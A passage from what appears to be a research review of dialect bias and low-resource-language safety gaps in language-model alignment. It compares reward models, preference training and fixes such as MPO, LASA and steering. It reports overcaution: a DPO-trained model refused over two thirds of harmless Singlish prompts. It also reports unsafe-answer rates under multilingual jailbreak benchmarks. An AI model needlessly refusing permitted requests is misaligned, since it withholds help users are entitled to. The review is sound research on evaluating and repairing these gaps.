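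When the prompt was in African American English (AAE), every reward model scored a standard English answer above the same answer machine-translated into AAE. Training with these reward models would therefore encourage a chatbot to reply to AAE speakers in standard English. It's debatable whether this is a fault, since many Black Americans in an earlier survey wanted standard English replies in formal settings.

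It is also unclear how much a reward model's bias affects the chatbot trained with it. If the chatbot never writes in AAE, a penalty for AAE answers has no effect on it. Misjudging standard English answers to AAE questions would matter more, but the accuracy test didn't cover this.

Ryan and colleagues found a case in which a reward model's bias didn't carry over to the language model trained with it. They had Starling's reward model score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its ranking of 19 foreign countries was very close to that of American adults in a 2017 Gallup poll. But after training with this reward model, Starling ranked countries much as the original Mistral model had. They suggest that a reward model has little influence on how a language model treats subjects that don't come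 up during preference training. The same may be true of AAE if the training prompts contain almost none.

### How much AAE is in the training data

Mire and colleagues found signs that AAE is rare in preference data. They scored samples from public preference datasets with a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much a text resembles AAE. The data behind 13 of the reward models averaged between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts that people wrote in AAE. These scores measure resemblance, not the share of texts written in AAE. They also vary too little between models to show whether a reward model trained on more AAE would make fewer mistakes.

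AAE is rare in pretraining text too. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied the same classifier to 12 pretraining collections of mostly English text. In most of them, it flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE. In FineWeb-Edu, which is limited to educational pages, it flagged 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers of AAE checked 1,054 of the flagged texts from C4, a widely used web collection, and found features of AAE in fewer than half. The classifier was least accurate when it was most confident. Only 23.0% of the texts it scored above 0.9 contained AAE, compared with 44.7% of those it scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the texts without AAE were lists of search terms or names of musicians. But the classifier probably also misses AAE in documents that are mostly in standard English.

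Some of the shortage comes from filters that developers use to clean web text. C4's developers removed every page containing a word on a list of offensive terms. This cut the total number of documents by about 8%, but cut the number flagged as AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than standard English. The filters were usually less likely to remove transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or song lyrics, but these transcripts are rare online.

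The African American English (AAE) that remains isn't very representative of how people speak. About 12% of the flagged documents in the filtered version of C4 shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Annotators thought 51% of the texts that did contain features of AAE were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated AAE. The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

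Haq and Saldías combine these findings into an account in which filters remove AAE from training data and reward models then penalise it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from separate measurements, and neither Deas and colleagues nor Mire and colleagues trained a chatbot on more AAE to see whether it improved. If developers filtered less AAE out of web data, the model might understand AAE better but also learn more stereotypes about its speakers.

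### Covert prejudice before and after preference training

*Aligning to What?* (2025) provides a much cleaner comparison for unfair judgements of AAE speakers than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which differed in more than human feedback. It started with the base version of Llama 3 8B, trained it in several ways and repeated matched guise probing after each. The three main methods were DPO, a related method called ORPO, and a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model. It also tested longer training, two other preference datasets and a different base model, Mistral 7B.

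When how strongly a model links traits with African American English (AAE) is plotted against how favourable those traits are, an unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 produced a U-shaped curve before any alignment, because it linked very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three alignment methods changed this shape much. Mistral's curve was different, and DPO barely changed it either. These patterns must therefore come from pretraining, at least in these two models.

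The researchers then tested whether a lack of AAE in the preference data caused the problem. They used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of the training examples into AAE, then trained one version of Llama 3 only on these and another on a half-and-half mix. The overall pattern stayed the same. Good and bad traits alike became slightly more associated with AAE, which doesn't make the model fairer.

This is decent evidence that adding AAE to ordinary preference data won't remove covert prejudice. But none of the examples rewarded equal treatment of the two dialects, so the result isn't evidence that preference training can't remove it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning directly for equal treatment reduced the bias for some traits.

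The training in *Aligning to What?* was also light, because it used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Li and colleagues suspected that LoRA weakened their results in larger models, but Shen and colleagues got almost the same rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages with LoRA (70.6%) as when they trained all the weights (70.0%).

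Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more alignment training, had a flatter curve than the base model when the AAE and standard English texts had the same meaning. Almost all traits, good and bad, were now more associated with standard English. The researchers interpret this as a new bias, but the chat model may just be less likely to follow AAE text with any of the trait words, which would be weak evidence of prejudice against the speaker. Heavy alignment may therefore have reduced the prejudice somewhat, but Meta's training involved too many changes at once to tell which was responsible.

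### Which stage is responsible for which gap

The table separates stages that researchers have tested before and after from those with only correlational evidence. The last column gives an experiment that none of these studies ran.

| Gap | Before-and-after evidence | Correlation only | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed refusals in low-resource languages | SFT: the gap grew from 3.0 to 13.2 points in Llama 2 | Pretraining: behaviour carries over less to languages with less text | Vary the amount of pretraining text and alignment data in one language separately |
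| Unfair judgements of AAE speakers | Pretraining: the pattern was present in Llama 3 and Mistral before alignment | Stereotyped AAE in web text | Pretrain two copies of a model, one without the stereotyped texts, and align them identically |
| Poorer understanding of Indian and Nigerian English | SFT: the gap grew from about 1 to as much as 17.1 points | None measured | Fine-tune one base model on the same examples in American, Indian and Nigerian English |
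| Poorer understanding of AAE | None | AAE's rarity in pretraining and preference data; less accurate reward models | Test one model on matched AAE and standard English questions after every stage |
| Worse answers in other languages | SFT: Zephyr got worse in most languages and Starling improved, from the same base model | Number of fine-tuning examples in each language | Add or remove examples in one language and change nothing else |

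No row of the table has much direct evidence that preference training causes the gaps, although the usual explanation blames English preference data. The reward models did have clear weaknesses in AAE and low-resource languages, but where researchers tested models before and after preference training, the gaps hardly changed. These tests used small models and mostly date from 2024. Developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, so preference training could matter more in current models.

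The experiment on refusals would be the most useful for deciding what to fix. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a small model, one with a little Hausa text and one with a lot. They would then align each copy in two ways, once with only English examples and once with the same examples plus some written by Hausa speakers. If pretraining is the main limit, the Hausa examples should help mainly the copy pretrained on a lot of Hausa. If the shortage is in the alignment data, they should help both copies. If refusals are also better in the high-Hausa copy than in the low-Hausa copy when both are aligned only in English, better pretraining can close part of the gap without Hausa safety data.

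## What has been tried to close the gaps

Researchers have tried to close these gaps by changing the training data, the training objective, the model's internal activations, or the input text. Several fixes for low-resource languages sharply reduced unsafe answers in small open models. Fixes for dialects have had more mixed results, partly because it is less clear what a good result would be.

### Translating training data into Hindi

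An obvious fix is to translate English alignment data into the language that lacks it. This worked badly in *The Language Barrier*, possibly because the translations were poor. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), Paul, Kamath and colleagues at Nvidia tried to improve the translations. Ordinary translation services often damage computer code, formulas and web addresses by treating them as text. The researchers told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to translate only the ordinary language into Hindi and leave the rest alone. They kept only the translations that another model gave full marks for qualities such as fluency and accuracy. This filter and a check that each answer still fitted its question removed about half of the 200,000 examples.

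Lemofouet and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as SFT on 200,000 unfiltered ones, or better. Every model also trained on the same 200,000 English examples. The tests covered conversation, following instructions and maths in Hindi, so they measured the quality of ordinary answers, not refusals. A related Hindi model provides a smaller result for preference data. *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024) reports that adding about 60,000 translated preference samples to about 200,000 English ones improved the model overall.

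The method is weakest for safety data. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so Paul and colleagues used Google Translate for those, which were about 5% of the data. The examples that teach a model to refuse therefore didn't benefit from the better translation method. The method also needs one model that translates well into the language and another that can judge the result. Such models exist for Hindi, but for a language like Tumbuka, where machine translation scored close to zero, the filter might discard almost all the data.

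### Real Singlish, with and without harmless prompts

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (*Safe at the Margins*, 2025) used posts from Singaporean internet forums instead of translations. They put the posts into prompts, had GPT-4o write refusals for the harmful ones, and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION on 25,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless.

They compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and such pairs are scarce in most low-resource languages. These are the results on new prompts from the same collection, in percent:

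| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure. But a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%, so the 99% probably comes from the refusal rate. The model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts, so nearly all the answers the classifier marked as toxic must also have counted as refusals. Some of those refusals may only have repeated offensive words from the prompt, so the true reduction may be larger than 83%.

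SFT produced most of the improvement. KTO's main advantage over DPO was that it refused far fewer harmless prompts, and this came more from the training data than from the loss function. DPO was trained only on harmful prompts, for which refusing was always the right answer. When KTO was trained only on those prompts, it also refused 30.6% of the harmless ones. DPO could probably learn to refuse fewer harmless prompts from pairs that rank a helpful answer above a needless refusal, but someone would have to create those pairs.

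A test with only harmful prompts would make DPO alone look like a success, although the model refused more than two thirds of harmless Singlish prompts. The other safety repairs may also cause refusals of harmless prompts that such a test would miss.

The best version lost about 3% on general benchmarks. Its rate of toxic answers on a separate English test also fell from 19.5% to 5.9%, so it learned more than the patterns in the Singlish prompts. However, Lim and colleagues didn't give the model matching prompts in standard English, so we can't tell whether the gap between the two varieties shrank.

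### Copying a stronger model's refusals

A developer could also copy the refusals of a model that is already safe in many languages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained smaller models to imitate them. All three of the main models then gave more unsafe answers on MultiJail:

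| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 |

The change in Llama could be due to chance, but the change in Gemma could not, since Gemma's rate averaged 19.7% in repeat training runs. o1-mini's own rate was only 3.1%, so its unsafe answers alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

A more likely cause is that many of its safe answers weren't plain refusals. An AI judge classified 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive historical subject or a safe response to an unsafe role-play. A small model may learn from these to engage with dangerous requests without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed.

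The original training also lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 5 to 8 percentage points, and scores still fell after the boundary answers were filtered out.

### Giving other languages the English preference

Many models already prefer safe answers to unsafe ones quite strongly in English. Multilingual reward gap optimization (*MPO*; Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to have an equally strong preference in other languages.

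They measure the preference with a reward gap, RG. For a harmful request with one safe and one unsafe answer, it is

RG = log P(safe answer) / tokens in safe answer − log P(unsafe answer) / tokens in unsafe answer

In this example, the final gaps are the averages that Zhao and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B, and the other numbers are invented:

| Language | Safe answer, 20 tokens | Unsafe answer, 40 tokens | Reward gap |
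|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10.0 / 20 = −0.50 | −83.2 / 40 = −2.08 | 1.58 |
| Swahili | −20.0 / 20 = −1.00 | −42.0 / 40 = −1.05 | 0.05 |

When the log scores are converted back to probabilities, the safe English answer is about 4.9 times as probable per token as the unsafe one, while the two Swahili answers are almost equally probable. The scores are divided by length because a long answer has a low total probability whatever it contains. Without that step, the Swahili totals of −20 and −42 would look like a strong preference for the safe answer, but most of that difference comes from length.

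Training then minimizes

loss = (β × RG in the other language − RG in English)² + |h − h₀|²

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed, and β is a scaling factor. With β = 1, the first term for Swahili is (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1.00, the term falls to (1.00 − 1.58)² = 0.34. The second term protects the model's English. It grows as the activations for an English prompt during training (h) differ more from those of the original model (h₀).

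The training set was tiny, with 100 preference pairs in English and machine translations of them into six languages. These are some of the unsafe-response rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, in percent:

| Language | Original | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| Average of six | 31.9 | 14.7 | 6.0 |

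DPO used the same pairs but hardly helped in Swahili. MPO may be less affected by poor translations because its target comes from the English pair, which has no translation errors. But copying English can't fully explain MPO's results, since the rates in all six languages ended up below the original English rate. The scoring also counted irrelevant answers as unsafe, so part of the improvement may come from clear refusals replacing confused responses.

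Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. Removing the term that protects English lowered the average unsafe-response rate slightly further, to 4.9%, but also lowered conversation scores from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10. Without dividing by length, the unsafe-response rate rose to 45.1%, which is worse than with no training. Replacing the English gap with one fixed number for every request either helped little or greatly reduced general ability.

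With the full method, scores for knowledge, maths and conversation stayed about the same or improved. Those tests would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, the problem DPO had in Singlish.

### Linking harm to refusal inside the model

MPO is much less effective in languages missing from its training data. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with MPO in only English, Chinese and Korean, the model's unsafe-response rate in Swahili fell from 56% to 46%. With their own method, LASA, and the same three languages, it fell to 13%.

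LASA puts a small harm classifier on the model's middle layers, where representations depend more on meaning than on language, and then trains the model to use the classifier's estimate when it answers. If the classifier detects harm in a Swahili prompt, the model can refuse even if it was never trained on refusals in Swahili.

In the main published result, LASA cut Llama 3.1 8B's average unsafe-response rate from 24.7% to 2.8% across ten languages and two benchmarks. Ordinary KTO training would have achieved much of this reduction. On MultiJail, KTO in the same three training languages lowered the average from 21.0% to 3.4%, compared with 1.7% for LASA. LASA's advantage over KTO is clearest for Qwen in Swahili, where KTO left the unsafe-response rate at 57%.

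This is good evidence that the model sometimes fails to refuse because it doesn't act on harm it already represents, as earlier tests of Qwen in Swahili suggested. But the classifier can only use information the model has, so LASA should help much less in languages where the model barely represents harm.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, restrict safety training to a small part of the model, which should limit damage to other abilities. They look for outputs within each layer that respond more to unsafe prompts than to safe ones, and select those that do so in every language they examine. Training then changes only the selected outputs, which make up 0.12% to 0.15% of the outputs they analysed in the two models for which they give a count.

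In Llama 3.1 8B, the new method reduced the average unsafe-response rate in English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali from 29.4% to 4.4%. The paper lists 5.1% for MPO, but this difference doesn't clearly show that the new method is better. The MPO figures are identical to those in Zhao and colleagues' paper, yet the two papers report different rates for the untrained model (65.7% and 49.5% in Bengali). The two methods are probably about equally effective in these languages.

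### Steering a model towards African American English

Activation steering can also make a model less likely to "correct" African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* computes a dialect direction from pairs of AAE and Standard American English (SAE) texts, much as other researchers compute the refusal direction. Adding this direction at four layers while the model runs pushes it towards AAE without changing its weights.

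Steering made the six models choose the African American English (AAE) ending after AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 41.3% to 65.4%. Fine-tuning on examples with matching dialects added only 6 to 12 points. Even with steering, the models chose the AAE ending only 50% to 66% of the time, so they still often switched to Standard American English.

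The side effects were mostly small. After Standard American English (SAE) text, the models chose the SAE ending at most 3 points less often. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5% in every model except Phi-3, where it rose by 19%.

Three AAE speakers on the research team also compared steered and unsteered writing without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered text 9.8% of the time. They also found exaggerated dialect, which many speakers dislike, less often in the steered text (5.1% versus 35.2%).

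Steering makes a model more likely to write African American English (AAE), but the study didn't test whether it makes the model judge AAE speakers more fairly. Steering would work best as an optional setting, like other ways of matching a user's dialect.

### Training for equal scores

Unfair judgements need a different fix. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the SAE and AAE versions of a tweet the same score, which was the score the original model had given the SAE version when rating it separately. For example, if the original model had given the SAE tweet 4 for articulation and the AAE tweet 3, the trained model learned to give both a 4.

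When the model rated new tweets separately, the bias shrank for half of the 12 traits. The results discussion lists laziness, unsophistication and incoherence among the traits that improved, and intelligence and articulation among those that got worse. But the introduction lists intelligence and articulation as improvements, so it is unclear which judgements became fairer.

The results were worse when the model rated the two versions side by side. The bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and laziness. The training used scores from separate ratings, which may explain why its benefits didn't carry over to side-by-side comparisons. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants would therefore get little benefit from the training.

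Telling the models to be fair reduced bias in the side-by-side ratings and sometimes worked better than the training, but the effect depended heavily on the wording and varied from run to run.

Equal scores are also not enough. A model could reach them by giving every tweet a similar score, and it might still favour SAE in decisions the training didn't cover. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that matching scores may not address the source of the bias.

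### Rewriting everyone in one style

The last repair removes the cue the model reacts to, without changing the model itself. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite bank complaints in one plain, polite style before a model decided what the customer should get. Priest tested this on 500 complaints from the main experiment, each in all 36 writing styles.

In GPT-4o-mini's decisions, rewriting the complaints reduced the gap between the college and high-school styles by 94%, and the gap between the highest and lowest social classes by 87%. Decisions were scored 0 for no action, 1 for a correction without payment and 2 for a payment. When only payments are counted, the education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the class gap fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

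The same rewriting reversed two gaps in the other system, Jev. Before the rewriting, Jev slightly favoured the older and college-educated styles. Afterwards it favoured the younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. The rewritten texts kept traces of the original vocabulary, so they didn't fully hide the writer's style. Averaging decisions over three rewritten styles brought Jev's gaps close to zero, but needed three times as many rewrites and decisions.

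Rewriting the complaints didn't clearly make individual decisions more consistent. The systems still responded to important facts almost as strongly as before, but at least one of two AI auditors found an important factual change in 6.5% of the rewritten complaints.

The risk of changing the meaning may be higher for AAE, which Priest didn't test. Even the human translators of the tweets Hofmann and colleagues used sometimes got the dialect wrong.

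### Fair treatment without erasing the dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues against fixes that translate African American English (AAE) into Standard American English, because they erase the dialect and leave the model's bias against it unchanged. An AAE speaker gets fair treatment only while the translation hides how they write.

This objection is strongest when other people see the translated text, as with a writing assistant. It is weaker when the text is used only for an automatic decision, because a job applicant may care more about getting the interview than about which version the model read. Even then, rewriting can remove useful information. Priest found that it made complaints less emotional, although distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

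Training for equal scores leaves the writer's words unchanged, but Kondapally and colleagues still use SAE scores as the standard. They chose those scores because they were less negative, not because they consider SAE better. This is a reasonable way to remove a penalty on a rating like intelligence, but it makes less sense for a trait like politeness, where the model may have scored the SAE tweet wrongly too. Training for equal scores would then repeat the error.

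### Which models the repairs have been tested on

| Repair | Models tested | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Hindi translations | 4 billion parameters | Training data |
| KTO for Singlish | 8 billion | Training data and method |
| Copying o1-mini's refusals | 2 to 14 billion | Training data |
| MPO | 7 to 9 billion | Training goal |
| LASA | 7 to 32 billion | Training and use of activations |
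| Safety Kernel | 8 to 9 billion | A small set of internal outputs |
| Steering towards AAE | 14 to 70 billion | Activations while the model runs |
| Training for equal scores | 8 billion | Training goal |
| Rewriting in one style | GPT-4o-mini and Jev | The text the model receives |

Only Priest's repair ran on commercial systems, including GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The other repairs need access to a model's weights or activations, so outside researchers can't try them on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. The developers of those models could try them, and may already use something similar.

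Some evidence suggests that the language repairs will work in larger models. LASA left average unsafe-response rates of about 3% to 4% in Qwen models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so its effect didn't shrink with size over that range. The evidence for the dialect repairs is weaker. Kondapally and colleagues trained only one small model, and Priest's method had opposite effects on two systems that received the same rewritten complaints. A company that adopts either dialect repair would need to test it on its own model, using real AAE and the kind of decision the model will make.
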